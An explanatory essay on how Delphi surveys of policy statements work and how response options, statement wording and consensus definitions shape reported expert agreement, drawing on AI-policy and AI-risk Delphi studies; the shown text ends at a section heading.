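# Delphi surveys of policy statements: how response options, wording and stakeholder framing shape the reported consensus

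## What a Delphi survey of policy statements is for

A Delphi survey collects the judgments of a group of experts without having them meet. The experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and then answer again. Researchers use the method for questions that measurement and established theory can't settle, such as when a technology will arrive, which treatments suit which patients and, more recently, what governments should do about artificial intelligence. The public usually sees the result as a sentence that begins "experts agree that" and includes a percentage.

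The Delphi method began as a forecasting tool, and its inventors wanted the most reliable estimate a group could give. The version for policy questions, which came some twenty years later, was meant to lay out the options and the arguments over them. Policy surveys often still use the forecasters' vocabulary of consensus, and this causes much of the difficulty in interpreting them.

### How a Delphi runs

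The organisers, meaning the team that writes the questions and reports the results, first recruit a panel. They choose people for their knowledge of the subject or their stake in it rather than at random. Many people they approach never reply. For the survey on European AI policy in *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) emailed 203 experts and received 22 answers to the first questionnaire.

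*RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023) describes the classical design, which often starts with open questions so that panellists can nominate the issues themselves. The organisers turn the answers into single-sentence statements, such as "The EU should regulate computing power". Each panellist then rates every statement on a numerical scale and writes down a reason for the rating.

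The organisers then calculate a typical answer for each statement, such as the median, and a measure of how much the answers vary. They add a summary of the panellists' reasons with the names removed. Panellists see this beside their own earlier ratings, which they may keep or change. The cycle repeats until the panel has completed a fixed number of rounds, reached sufficient agreement, or stopped changing its answers, depending on the study. Published studies run from two to seven rounds, most of them near the lower end. The final report gives the last ratings and usually lists the statements that met the organisers' definition of consensus.

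Anonymity is meant to keep participants from deferring to the most senior person present, and to let them change their minds in response to the feedback without losing face.

### Estimating bombs and dates at RAND

The Delphi method came out of Project Delphi, a US Air Force-sponsored study at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California, in the early 1950s. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer questioned seven experts: four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*. They asked the experts to choose targets in American industry as a Soviet planner would, and to estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut munitions output by a given amount. Dalkey and Helmer (1963) described the work in a journal article, *An Experimental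 Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, and gave its purpose as obtaining "the most reliable opinion consensus" of a group of experts. The method became more widely known through *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964). Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, heard from 82, and sent six panels four questionnaires each, about two months apart. They mostly asked panellists to estimate when developments would happen. The median panellist, for instance, gave reliable weather forecasts an even chance of arriving by 1975, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1972 to 1988.

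*Analysis of the Future* (Helmer, 1967) describes one question from that study, which asked a panel to estimate the year in which a machine would understand standard IQ tests and score above 150. The first answers ran as late as 2100. The organisers sent back the median and the range that held the middle half of the answers, and anyone whose revised answer still fell outside that range had to say why. In the third round the panellists read those reasons, and the remaining holdouts had to explain why the opposing arguments had not persuaded them. In the fourth round the organisers circulated these criticisms and collected final estimates. Panellists without strong convictions had meanwhile moved toward the middle. The final median was 1990, with the middle half of the answers between 1985 and 2000.

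That forecast can now be checked. In 2026 TrackingAI, which keeps a public leaderboard of AI systems' scores on the Mensa Norway IQ test, put OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro at 150, according to CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test*. The company's o3 had scored 136 the year before. The panel may have had a different test in mind, but its median was too early by about 35 years, and even the late end of the range it had converged on was too early by about 25. RAND's *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (2020) counts many of the study's other forecasts as having come true, including artificial organs.

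### Turoff's change of purpose

In 1970 the American information scientist Murray Turoff published a design for what he called a policy Delphi, and he described it more fully in a chapter of Linstone and Turoff's 1975 handbook, *The Delphi Method*. He defined a policy issue as one for which there are "no experts, only informed advocates and referees". An analyst may be able to estimate the cost of an option, but if that estimate settled the issue for everybody, it would no longer be a policy issue.

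A decision-maker therefore has little use for a panel that gives a single answer. Turoff thought decision-makers want to see all the options and the evidence for each, so a policy Delphi is designed to draw out the strongest opposing views. Consensus is not its main aim, and a sponsor may even ask for a design that makes consensus unlikely. He pictured ten to fifty people doing this as groundwork for a committee, which would then meet already knowing where views differ.

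He gave the exercise three possible objectives: to make sure that every option is considered, to estimate the consequences of each, and to find out how acceptable each would be. He was confident only about the first. The other two require the organisers to work out why panellists disagree, because two panellists who oppose a rule can give it the same rating for different reasons. One may be unsure of its effects, while the other may be sure that it will cost their employer money.

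Turoff divided the work into six phases. Applied to the regulation of computing power, they might go like this:

1. Formulate the issue. Is the worry the hardware itself, or the few companies that can afford it?
2. Bring out the options, which might include licences, a duty to report large training runs, public computing centres, or leaving things alone.
3. Take initial positions, to see which options everyone already accepts, which are too minor to pursue and which divide the panel.
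4. Get the reasons for the disagreements: the facts, assumptions and values on which each side relies.
5. Have the panel evaluate those reasons, argument by argument.
6. Re-evaluate the options in the light of that evaluation.

In theory the process takes five rounds. Most organisers cut it to three or four by writing the obvious issues and an initial list of options themselves, and by asking for positions and assumptions together in the first questionnaire. Turoff accepted this shortcut but noted that ideas the panellists add along the way do not go through every stage.

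Two early exercises in his chapter show what the later phases contribute. In San Mateo County, California, around 80 residents rated options for the county government on a seven-point scale of agreement. They added some options and agreed on certain points, but the organisers could not explore why they disagreed on the others. In a 1970 study of civil defence policy, by contrast, respondents circled "should" or "should not" within each statement and developed the best arguments they could for the various sides. They wrote about eight times as much as the organisers had sent them.

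Turoff also noticed that some panels begin in agreement and end in disagreement because the members discover that the issue is harder than they had thought. This shift can count as a result in a policy Delphi, though it would look like failure in a forecasting study.

The name alone does not reliably indicate which of these things a team has done. *The art in policy Delphi practice* (Vicente Oliva, 2026) reviews 164 policy Delphi studies and notes that the field has no universally accepted framework for designing or analysing them.

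### Why agreement on a policy is not accuracy

The survey by Ojanen and colleagues contains questions of both sorts. In mid-2024 their panellists judged how likely it was that safety concerns would lead to severe restrictions on ever larger AI models within a few years. Nearly half thought it unlikely, and most of the rest chose the middle answer. When Ojanen and colleagues wrote up the study, they could begin to check these answers against events, and they noted that no concrete restrictions of this kind had appeared.

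In the second round, 19 panellists rated a statement that the EU should proactively regulate the infrastructure, computing power and chips behind AI, "instead of merely focusing on the downstream use cases". Eleven (58%) agreed, four chose the middle answer and four disagreed. Agreement fell just short of the study's 60% threshold for even a low level of consensus.

No later event will show that the eleven supporters were right. If the EU regulates chips and European industry prospers, an opponent can reply that it would have prospered more without the rules. Supporters and opponents might even predict the same consequences and still disagree, because one side cares more about market power and the other about growth. The 58% agreement describes the opinions of 19 people in 2024, as 95% agreement would have done.

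A "should" statement usually includes predictions, and specialists may well be good at those. Ojanen and colleagues, for example, remark that rules on computing power could quickly become obsolete if models grow more efficient, which readers can check in a few years. But a rating of 4 out of 5 does not show which predictions the panellist had in mind. Organisers who want credit for their panel's foresight have to ask for predictions separately, for instance whether chip controls will still constrain the leading developers in 2030. Anyone who wants to defer to the panel on what should be done needs grounds other than foresight, such as the quality of its reasons.

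Researchers have disputed how much a Delphi improves accuracy, even on questions with known answers. In *The Delphi Method*, a RAND memorandum on experiments with factual questions, Dalkey (1969) reported that anonymous feedback improved the group's accuracy more often than not. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, also for RAND, concluded that the conventional method was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. Anyone who trusts a policy survey because of the method's reputation for accuracy is therefore relying on a disputed claim.

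### Agreement, closeness, stability and correctness

Reports of Delphi surveys use "consensus" for several properties that do not always occur together. Agreement is the share of panellists who accept the statement. Closeness is how near the answers are to one another, wherever they fall on the scale. Stability means that panellists give the same answers from one round to the next, and correctness means that the panel's judgment is true.

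In the invented ratings below, five panellists, A to E, rated every statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Ratings of 4 and 5 count as agreement.

| Statement | Round 1 (A, B, C, D, E) | Round 2 (A, B, C, D, E) | Agree in round 2 | Lowest and highest rating in round 2 | Panellists who changed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The EU will license the largest AI training runs by 2030 | 4, 4, 4, 5, 4 | 4, 4, 4, 5, 4 | 5 of 5 | 4 and 5 | 0 | No licences by 2030 |
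| The EU should license the largest AI training runs | 5, 5, 5, 1, 1 | 5, 5, 5, 1, 1 | 3 of 5 | 1 and 5 | 0 | None possible |
| The EU should keep a public register of large data centres | 3, 3, 2, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 2, 3, 3 | 0 of 5 | 2 and 3 | 0 | None possible |
| The EU should build a public computing centre | 5, 4, 4, 2, 1 | 2, 1, 4, 5, 4 | 3 of 5 | 1 and 5 | 4 | None possible |

The panel agrees unanimously on the forecast about licences, and its ratings are tightly grouped and stable, but the panel is wrong. Ratings are just as stable on whether the EU should license training runs, but the panel is split into two entrenched camps. Panellists' ratings of the register are very close together, although none of them supports it. A team that defines consensus as a narrow spread would list the register as a consensus statement, and a hurried reader could take that for an endorsement.

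The computing centre is the case readers are most likely to miss. Three of the five panellists agree in both rounds, so a report that gives only totals will show no change, even though four of the five changed sides. Assessing stability requires each person's answers, or at least a count of how many changed.

*An exploration of the use of simple statistics to measure consensus* gives real data from three rounds of ratings of a single statement. The share of ratings on the agreeing side was 82%, then 100%, then 92%, while the share who strongly agreed fell from 27% to zero and then rose to 25%. A team that stopped after the second round would have reported unanimous agreement, even though no one strongly agreed.

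Panelists' answers also tend to converge whether or not anyone has learned anything. In RAND's experiments, the spread of answers usually shrank from round to round (Dalkey, 1968, *Experiments in Group Prediction*). *Consensus measurement in Delphi studies* (von der Gracht, 2012) treats measuring consensus as an important part of the analysis but not as the aim of the technique, a distinction that headlines about expert consensus rarely make.

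### A Delphi and a one-round poll

Newspapers and policy papers also use "expert consensus" to describe the results of a single questionnaire sent to experts. Khodyakov and colleagues find this confusion common enough to recommend that organisers explain to panellists how a Delphi survey differs from a one-off questionnaire.

Turoff used an office budget to illustrate how a Delphi differs from a poll. A poll asks each department what it expects to spend over the next five years, while a Delphi asks each department to project every department's budget and then a feasible total for the whole organisation, so that people have to consider their own claims alongside everyone else's. They then see one another's figures and make new projections.

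A single round can measure agreement and closeness, but not stability or whether people would keep their views after hearing the other side's arguments. A poll, however, can draw a large random sample and so estimate what a whole profession thinks before any discussion. A Delphi panel is too small and too carefully chosen for that, so its percentage describes what a few selected people believe after some discussion.

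A study with two rounds can still report a percentage that is only a poll result. Vicente Oliva requires a second round because it lets participants review the group's earlier answers. Ojanen and colleagues used theirs mainly to ask new questions about concrete policies. They shared general findings from the first round but not the full results, and 7 of the 19 second-round respondents had not taken part before. They acknowledge this and defend the choice, since they wanted a wide range of options more than a group position. But the panel rated the statement on computing power only once, so the 58% is a poll result even though the study has "Policy Delphi" in its title. Nobody knows what the same 19 people would have answered after reading each other's reasons.

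## Writing the statements, and what a rejected vague statement means

Ojanen and colleagues' statement on computing power covers infrastructure, computing power and chips, so someone who would regulate data centres but not chips has no obvious answer. "Proactively" might mean requiring licences next year or just watching the market more closely. The closing words, about "merely focusing on the downstream use cases", presuppose that the EU does this now. The four panellists who disagreed may all oppose rules on computing power, but a supporter of such rules could also have disagreed because they thought the last clause was unfair to existing EU law.

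Organisers settle the wording early and have few chances to correct it. In his chapter in Linstone and Turoff, Turoff warns that votes on policy items are very sensitive to wording, and he allows a month or more to write the first questionnaire.

### How vagueness raises agreement and how it lowers it

Panellists can all agree with the statement "Advanced AI needs appropriate oversight" while having different kinds of oversight in mind. The head of safety at an AI company may think of the company's own review board, a civil servant of inspectors, and a campaigner of a public veto over new models. Because each interprets "appropriate" by a personal standard, the organisers can report 100% agreement among people who would disagree about what a law should require.

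A vague statement can also lose votes. A lawyer on the panel may refuse to endorse a statement that doesn't specify who would oversee what, because someone else will settle its meaning later. She might disagree, choose the midpoint, or select a no-judgment option if there is one. A panellist whose employer would have to comply has a further reason for caution, and may read the statement in the broadest way its wording allows.

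Whether people accept or reject a vague statement probably depends on what the writer has left out. A statement that promises a benefit without mentioning the drawbacks is easy to accept, but if it creates a duty without setting limits, the people who would carry that duty have good reason to reject it. Habit also favours acceptance. The American Foundation for the Blind (AFB) surveyed an expert panel about AI and disability, and its *Appendix D* lists the 45 statements on which the panel did not reach consensus. AFB remarks there that people are generally more willing to express agreement than disagreement.

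### Experiments on length, abstraction and words of probability

Salancik, Wenger and Helfer published an early test in 1971, *The Construction of Delphi Event Statements*, which Linstone and Turoff summarise. Panellists in a Delphi about computers estimated when new applications would arrive, and the researchers measured the complexity of each description by its word count. They measured agreement by how much information, in bits, the distribution of answers carried, so bunched dates scored higher than scattered ones. In the usual version of this calculation, a panel choosing among four periods scores two bits if everyone picks the same one and zero if the panel splits evenly among them.

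Agreement was low for the shortest and longest descriptions and peaked at 20 to 25 words. Panellists needed fewer words to agree on an application they knew well, and extra words lowered agreement on familiar applications but raised it on unfamiliar ones. Non-experts' agreement rose steadily with length. Experts' agreement was very high for descriptions of moderate length, higher than non-experts' ever was, but very low for long ones. Linstone and Turoff compare these experts to Talmudic scholars disputing over minutiae.

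A range of 20 to 25 words is a poor rule for policy statements. It comes from one survey about dates, and a word count doesn't distinguish a clause that makes the meaning more precise from one that adds a second claim. A policy statement that names an actor, an action, a threshold and a date can easily exceed 25 words and still be clearer than a short one.

Markmann, Spickermann and colleagues (2021) analysed about 32,000 observations in *Improving the question formulation in Delphi‐like surveys*. According to Steinbeis-SIBE's *Meta study on the Delphi method published*, these came from 33 Delphi studies run over two years with almost 2,000 experts from more than 50 countries. Markmann and colleagues used the Linguistic Category Model, which ranks words from concrete to abstract. For instance, "the company tested the model" describes something a bystander could have watched, whereas "the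 company is responsible" is a general judgment. They also looked at the amount of information in each question.

Abstract language and lengthy questions were both associated with less extreme answers and less variance among panellists. A vague statement can therefore produce a tight cluster of moderate ratings. This makes consensus easier to reach if the organisers define it as a narrow spread, but harder if they require strong agreement. Abstract questions often have abstract subjects, however, and an analysis across many surveys can't fully separate the effect of the wording from that of the subject. Having panellists rate two versions of the same question could.

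These results seem to conflict with the older ones on length, in which experts' answers varied more when the descriptions were long. The answer format may explain the difference, because people who are unsure about a date can write down almost any year, while people who are unsure about a rating tend to choose one near the middle of the scale. Most policy surveys use ratings, so the results from Markmann and colleagues are the better guide to them.

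Panellists can also interpret probability words differently. AFB's panel failed to agree on whether AI applications in education are "likely to become punitive". Two panellists who both put the chance at 60% could answer differently if only one of them calls 60% likely. Words such as "possible" may also change which outcome people have in mind. Earlier research had found that people connect "possible" and "unlikely" with extreme outcomes, and overestimate how probable those outcomes are. If a battery usually lasts three to five hours, for example, people may say it is "possible" that it will last five. Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen's *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes (not extreme ones)* tested whether people simply like to predict extremes. Participants who had seen how often different outcomes occurred preferred to predict the middle, most likely ones, although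 they still overestimated the likelihood of those outcomes. This suggests that the wording leads people to choose extremes. A panel asked whether it is "possible" that AI trading systems will cause losses may thus divide between people who picture small losses and people who picture a crash. The organisers can avoid most of this ambiguity by stating the size of the loss and asking for a percentage.

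### Compound statements and hidden premises

AFB gives several reasons why a panel may fail to agree on a statement. Some members may strongly agree while others disagree or feel neutral, and some may expect a different future. The statement itself may also be the cause, either because panellists interpreted it differently or because it assumes a premise that some of them would not accept.

AFB doesn't match these reasons to particular statements, but some on the list are likely candidates. One is that AI should make applications for benefits "easier to fill out and expedite approvals". A panellist might welcome help with the form but dread a machine that decides the claim, particularly since another statement on the list is that faulty systems for determining eligibility are a matter of life and death. A second candidate is that AI will "significantly transform productivity, creating new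 opportunities and necessitating retraining" within one to two years. A panellist who expects the retraining but not the opportunities has to decide which half matters more. A third is that AI is already appropriately regulated, and that discrimination by means of AI is still discrimination. The second half is a claim about existing law, and a critic of that law could well accept it.

Hidden premises are harder to spot because the sentence may look like a single claim. One of AFB's statements attributes unfair accusations of cheating against disabled students to the generative AI in their assistive software. A panellist who agrees that the accusations are unfair but suspects another cause has to reject the whole statement. Another statement predicts that more self-driving cars will give people accessible transport without needing a driving licence. Whether such cars should require a licence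 was a separate statement on the list, and the panel didn't agree on that one either.

A panel can reject a compound statement even when most of its members accept each part. If 80% of a panel accept each of five parts, the share who accept all five can be anywhere from zero, if a different fifth of the panel objects to each part, to 80%, if the same fifth objects to all of them.

Splitting a statement does not guarantee agreement on the parts. AFB had three separate statements on software that monitors employees: that it violates reasonable accommodations for disabled workers, that it disrupts accessibility, and that it interferes with privacy about disability. None reached consensus, but the separate results show that the panel was divided on all three, which the result for a combined statement could not have shown.

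### Finding out what a "disagree" rejected

To interpret a rejection, the organisers need the panellist's comment and a new item in the next round that tests what the comment seems to mean. The table below gives invented comments and new items for AFB's statement on benefits applications.

| Comment from a panellist who disagrees | What the panellist seems to reject | Item to add in the next round |
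|---|---|---|
| "Claimants should deal with a human being." | The policy | None |
| "Is this optional? I'd accept it as one way to apply." | The wording | Agencies should offer AI help with the form to applicants who ask for it |
| "You're assuming the software understands disability rules." | A premise | If AI help is as accurate as help from trained staff, agencies should offer it |
| "Yes for the form, no for the decision." | One half | Two items, one on filling out forms and one on approving claims |

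The original statement should stay in the questionnaire beside the new ones. If the panellist who asked whether the help was optional accepts the new version but still rejects the old one, the problem was probably the wording. If he rejects both, his comment may have been a polite way to avoid stating a broader objection. Organisers who replace the original won't know whether support rose because the statement became clearer, the policy became milder, or the other panellists' arguments were persuasive.

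The conditional version also needs a separate item on accuracy. A panellist can agree that agencies should offer accurate AI help but doubt that accurate help will exist in the next ten years. Without the separate item, a careless analyst would count this person as supporting offering it now.

Turoff's drafting rules serve the same purpose. He lets panellists propose changes of wording, and enters each proposal as a new item instead of editing the old one. He would split "if A and B are true" into two items but keeps "if A then B" statements, which he finds useful. He wants co-workers who did not help design the questionnaire to try it before it goes out, because they will very probably find confusing items. He also wants at least two people on the team, so that each can check the other's work. Ideally, one knows the subject without being committed to a side, and the other is a good editor.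 Goldstein, who ran a Delphi on the steel and ferroalloy industries, warns in the same volume against edits that change a statement's meaning between the first and second rounds.

The University of Delaware put some of this into practice in a Delphi on coastal planning that it ran in 1971 and 1972. One question asked who should have the authority to regulate if standards for the marine environment are to be maintained. The choices included a state agency, a county agency, the municipalities and a new organisation. Respondents could name a regulator without first deciding whether the standards were worth having. Another question asked separately who should set limits on environmental quality and who should decide the uses of the shore, the seabed and the water.

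Turoff notes that the material in a policy Delphi can grow rapidly as new versions of statements come in. A less visible problem is that if the organisers soften a statement after every objection, they may eventually get everyone to agree to a version that wouldn't require anyone to do anything. Organisers can check for this by asking what a government that adopted each new version would have to do differently.

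### One majority rewritten as several results

Suppose 20 panellists rate this invented statement: "The government should soon require independent tests of powerful AI models and stop the release of unsafe ones." Fourteen agree, two choose the midpoint and four disagree, so 70% of the panel agrees.

Nearly every part of the sentence is open to interpretation. It does not identify the government, and it asks for two actions at once. Its scope is unclear, since a company can use a model in-house for months before releasing it. It also gives no threshold for "powerful" and no date for "soon". For the second round, the organisers write a precise base version and a separate item for each part that might have divided the panel. They use the number of arithmetic operations in a model's training as a rough measure of its size. The same 20 people rate every item.

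| Part | Item | Agree | Midpoint | Disagree | Agreement share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base version | By the end of 2028, the UK government should require outside tests of any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, before its public release | 16 | 1 | 3 | 80% |
| Actor | An international agency should impose this requirement instead of the UK government | 4 | 3 | 13 | 20% |
| Action | The UK government should also have the legal power to block the release of a model that fails | 9 | 2 | 9 | 45% |
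| Scope | The requirement should also cover models that companies use only in-house | 11 | 3 | 6 | 55% |
| Threshold | The requirement should start at 10²⁵ operations, so that it covers more models | 7 | 4 | 9 | 35% |
| Date | The requirement should not begin before 2031 | 5 | 2 | 13 | 25% |

Support for testing is broader than the first round suggested, with 16 in favour rather than 14. Of the four who had disagreed, two had written that they feared a state veto on software, and a third had written that "powerful" could cover a spam filter. All three accept the base version, as does one of the two who had chosen the midpoint. Two earlier supporters no longer agree because they want an international agency to do the testing.

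Support for stopping releases is much weaker, with nine panellists in favour of a legal power to block them and nine against. At least five of the 14 who agreed with the original statement therefore either meant something milder by "stop" or have changed their minds. Since 16 of the 20 panellists back the tests, at least five (16 + 9 − 20) and at most nine want both the tests and the power to block. A newspaper report after the first round that 70% of experts want the government to stop unsafe AI would have overstated support for blocking releases.

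Six items still don't cover every possible law. Two choices for each of five parts would make 2⁵ = 32 statements, and few panellists would finish a questionnaire that long. Someone might accept the lower threshold only if the government has no power to block releases. The table would not show this, so organisers have to look for such conditions in the comments.

### Defined thresholds in a survey of 272 AI experts

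Even careful definitions leave room for disagreement about meaning. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report a three-round Delphi with 272 experts from 37 countries and are unusually frank about where their definitions fell short. The panel rated risks instead of policies, but it also judged who should be responsible for addressing those risks.

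Panellists needed at least two years of relevant experience or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Saeri and colleagues recruited them through direct invitations, referrals, a public form and professional networks. Of the 826 people they invited directly or through referrals, 163 (20%) completed the survey. The rounds ran in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 panellists (79%) completed all three. Panellists rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

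The questionnaire covered 24 risks, including fraud, job losses, and AI that pursues its own goals. For each, panellists distributed 100 percentage points over five levels of harm that might occur within five years. They did this once for "business as usual" and once for a world with "pragmatic mitigations". They also rated how vulnerable 14 economic sectors and seven kinds of actor were, and how much responsibility each kind of actor had.

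Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. Of the figures shown for the leading risks, the highest was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, which include skill at deception and weapons development, followed by 21% for weapons and cyberattacks and 18% for power centralisation. With pragmatic mitigations, all 24 risks stayed at 5% or more, and five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. Panellists judged AI users and other affected people the most vulnerable, and assigned most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

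How alarming the percentages are depends on what "catastrophic" means. Saeri and colleagues defined every level for ten kinds of harm, three of which appear here.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None to minor injuries | Less than $10,000 | None to minor violations |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns |
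| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to more than $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

This is much better than leaving "catastrophic" undefined. But the entries in a row are joined by "or", so each level is a compound statement. A panellist who gives inequality and unemployment an 11% chance of catastrophe may be thinking of a million deaths or of a $100 billion loss, which is less than a thousandth of a year's world output. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that panellists may have concentrated on one kind of harm, and that the entries in a row may not be equally bad. They suggest that authoritarian lock-in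 might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to one million. The lower rows look at least as uneven, and one lists election interference beside a loss of $10,000.

The scale also has a gap between $10 billion and $100 billion. In a pilot, six experts tried out the questionnaire while thinking aloud, which showed that a $10 billion threshold for catastrophic loss was too low because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. Saeri and colleagues raised the threshold to $100 billion but left the top of "severe" at $10 billion. As a result, no level covers a loss of $50 billion, which is the total for a risk that costs $10 billion a year over the study's five years.

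They warn that small changes in the definitions could move individual risks across the 10% line, and that the percentages summarise beliefs, not measured frequencies. The estimate for false and misleading information, for example, is 12.8%, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.9% to 18.1%, which spans the 10% line. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold for catastrophe at about 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for 2030. The difference in definition must account for some of the gap, but the tournaments also had different participants, which may account for part of it.

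In their comments, some panellists objected to the questions. One, writing about systems that perform worse for some groups, asked whether to count all the harm or only the harm beyond what would happen without AI. The example was a statistical formula that overestimates some patients' kidney function and so keeps them from getting transplants. The alternative might be an expensive blood test that the same patients could not get. Two experts who agreed on the medical facts could therefore give very different ratings, depending on which harm they counted.

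"Responsibility" also combined an actor's obligation to deal with a risk, its capability to do so and its part in causing the harm. A regulator may have a strong obligation but little capability, and the difference is lost in a single rating from one to five. Saeri and colleagues also put providers of data and providers of computing power into one category, then concluded from the comments that the two differ in both vulnerability and responsibility.

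The item on AI welfare caused the most trouble. It concerned the treatment and possible rights of AI systems that might be sentient, but none of the ten kinds of harm covered harm to an AI system. The instructions told panellists to use the column for human and civil rights and "adjust for AI systems where appropriate". One panellist thought the risk was more than 99.999% likely to amount to nothing, but that otherwise the suffering could exceed that of all factory farming by many orders of magnitude. Another thought current systems very probably can't suffer, and worried about harmful decisions by people who believe otherwise. Several said their ratings reflected uncertainty about the framing rather than a view of how much the risk matters.

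A low score on this item could mean that the panellist thought machines have no welfare, thought their welfare matters but the scale doesn't cover it, or was guessing what the question meant. Saeri and colleagues left the item out of their main figures and caution against reading its low ratings as a judgment that the risk is unimportant. Their headline finding that all 24 risks have at least a 5% chance of catastrophe still includes the item, so a reader who accepts the caution would treat it as a finding about 23 risks.

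### The case for a broad first round

Saeri and colleagues deliberately described the second scenario only in vague terms, as one in which organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI". A precise package of measures would have committed the panel to a policy forecast that many might reject. A figure such as a percentage of GDP might have anchored people on a number whose practical meaning was unclear even to specialists. Participants in the pilot took the phrase to mean realistic, near-term measures.

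Saeri and colleagues accept that panellists may still have imagined different policies, and the comments support this. On misaligned AI, one panellist attributed much of the improvement to slower AI progress and to rules that force companies to adopt basic internal security. On toxic content, another listed better filters, labels for synthetic media and pressure from advertisers. Slowing AI progress is a far larger intervention than labelling synthetic media, though the two comments concern different risks. The drop from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities therefore can't be credited to any particular policy.

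Starting with broad statements has other advantages. Linstone and Turoff note that statements inevitably reflect the culture, biases and knowledge of whoever writes them, which is why Gordon and Helmer started with blank questionnaires. If the organisers open with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, panellists may spend the first round arguing about the number even though they would have preferred a law based on what a model can do. Precise statements also take up more of the panel's time. Saeri and colleagues kept their 24 broad categories partly because finer ones would have required more work than was sustainable in a three-round survey.

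Open questions can produce specific answers. Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer, in another chapter of the same volume, describe an experimental Delphi on transport planning. Each participant received a map, a description of an imaginary situation and five blank cards on which to write up to five objectives. The organisers then grouped the resulting 77 objectives into broader goals. They started with objectives because earlier experiments had shown that people drift toward generalities when they start with goals, and that deriving goals from objectives is much easier than the reverse. Organisers of an AI survey could likewise ask each panellist for up to five specific measures, including who should take them and by when, without suggesting any themselves.

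Some broad statements are worth putting to a vote separately. It makes sense to ask whether a government should regulate AI development at all before asking about thresholds, because the detailed questions are unnecessary if the panel rejects regulation. If the panel agrees, it has endorsed only the principle. The organisers can use that result to choose the next items, but they can't cite it as support for any specific law they later recommend.

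## Choosing the answers respondents may give: neutral, "don't know" and "no judgment"

Ojanen and colleagues' statement on computing power narrowly missed the 60% threshold for consensus, with 11 of 19 panellists in agreement. Four others chose the middle answer, but their ratings alone don't show why. Any of them may have wanted milder rules, known little about chips, or preferred not to take a side. If one of the four had declined to rate the statement, and the organisers had counted only those who rated it, agreement would have been 11 of 18, or 61%, enough for consensus.

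### Six meanings of a non-committal answer

The invented respondents who made these comments might all choose the midpoint of a plain five-point agreement scale when rating the statement that the EU should license the largest AI training runs.

| Comment | What the panellist means | Answer that would record it |
|---|---|---|
| "A duty to report them would do. Licences go a bit far." | A considered middle view | A midpoint |
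| "It would stop some dangerous models and hand the market to three companies." | The arguments balance | A midpoint with that label |
| "I haven't read enough about this yet." | Ignorance | "Don't know" |
| "I'm a labour lawyer." | Lack of competence | "Outside my expertise" |
| "Who would issue the licence?" | The statement is unclear | "Unclear", with a comment |
| "My employer is lobbying on this." | Unwillingness to go on record | "Prefer not to answer" |

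If organisers record the panellist who wants a reporting duty as "don't know", they lose that panellist's opinion about the policy. They also misrepresent the labour lawyer if they place her at the midpoint, because she has no opinion.

People also choose a single "don't know" option for different reasons. *Scale sensitive response behavior* lists five besides ignorance, which the survey researchers Krosnick and Fabrigar had summarised in 1997. Respondents may have mixed feelings or a neutral view when the scale has no option for either. They may also not understand the question, be unsure what the points on the scale mean, or want to finish with little effort.

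Delphi surveys in health research often include a "don't know" or "no judgment" option. *The COMET Handbook*, a guide to agreeing on which outcomes all trials of a condition should measure, describes an "unable to score" category for panellists who lack the expertise. In a study of ear disease in children with cleft palate, some speech and language therapists chose not to score the more clinical outcomes. *coreSCD*, a Delphi on outcomes for sickle cell trials, instead offered "Don't Know/No Opinion" for panellists who had no opinion, were unsure how important the outcome was, or could not form a view because of other uncertainties. A doctor who had read every trial and found the results contradictory could therefore give the same answer as someone who had never heard of the outcome.

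Anonymity should remove most reasons for declining to record a view, provided panellists believe their answers are anonymous. *The Policy Delphi*, Turoff's chapter in the 1975 handbook, recommends a procedure that prevents even the organisers from matching responses to panellists.

### "Neutral" on a probability scale

When a statement is a forecast, the midpoint can also mean a probability of about 50%. Many of Ojanen and colleagues' panellists gave the middle answer on whether severe restrictions on AI models were likely. Some may have studied the politics and concluded that the chances were even, while others may have had no idea how likely the restrictions were.

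A panellist who answers 50% is making a forecast, because about half of the events they give that probability should happen. Someone with no idea has made no forecast, and 50% would often be a poor guess at what they would say if pressed. For example, few people who know nothing about European law would give a 50% chance that the EU will adopt a licensing law in March 2029, because most laws aren't adopted in any given month.

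The word "neutral" makes this worse because it describes an attitude rather than a likelihood. A panellist who would be content with either outcome can truthfully choose "neutral" even when nearly certain which one will occur. Even "moderately likely" could mean 30% or 60%.

Organisers can avoid most of the problem by asking for a percentage and putting a separate "no judgment" option beside it. Some people will still write 50 to mean "don't know", so the instructions should tell them not to.

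### Turoff's rule and his four scales

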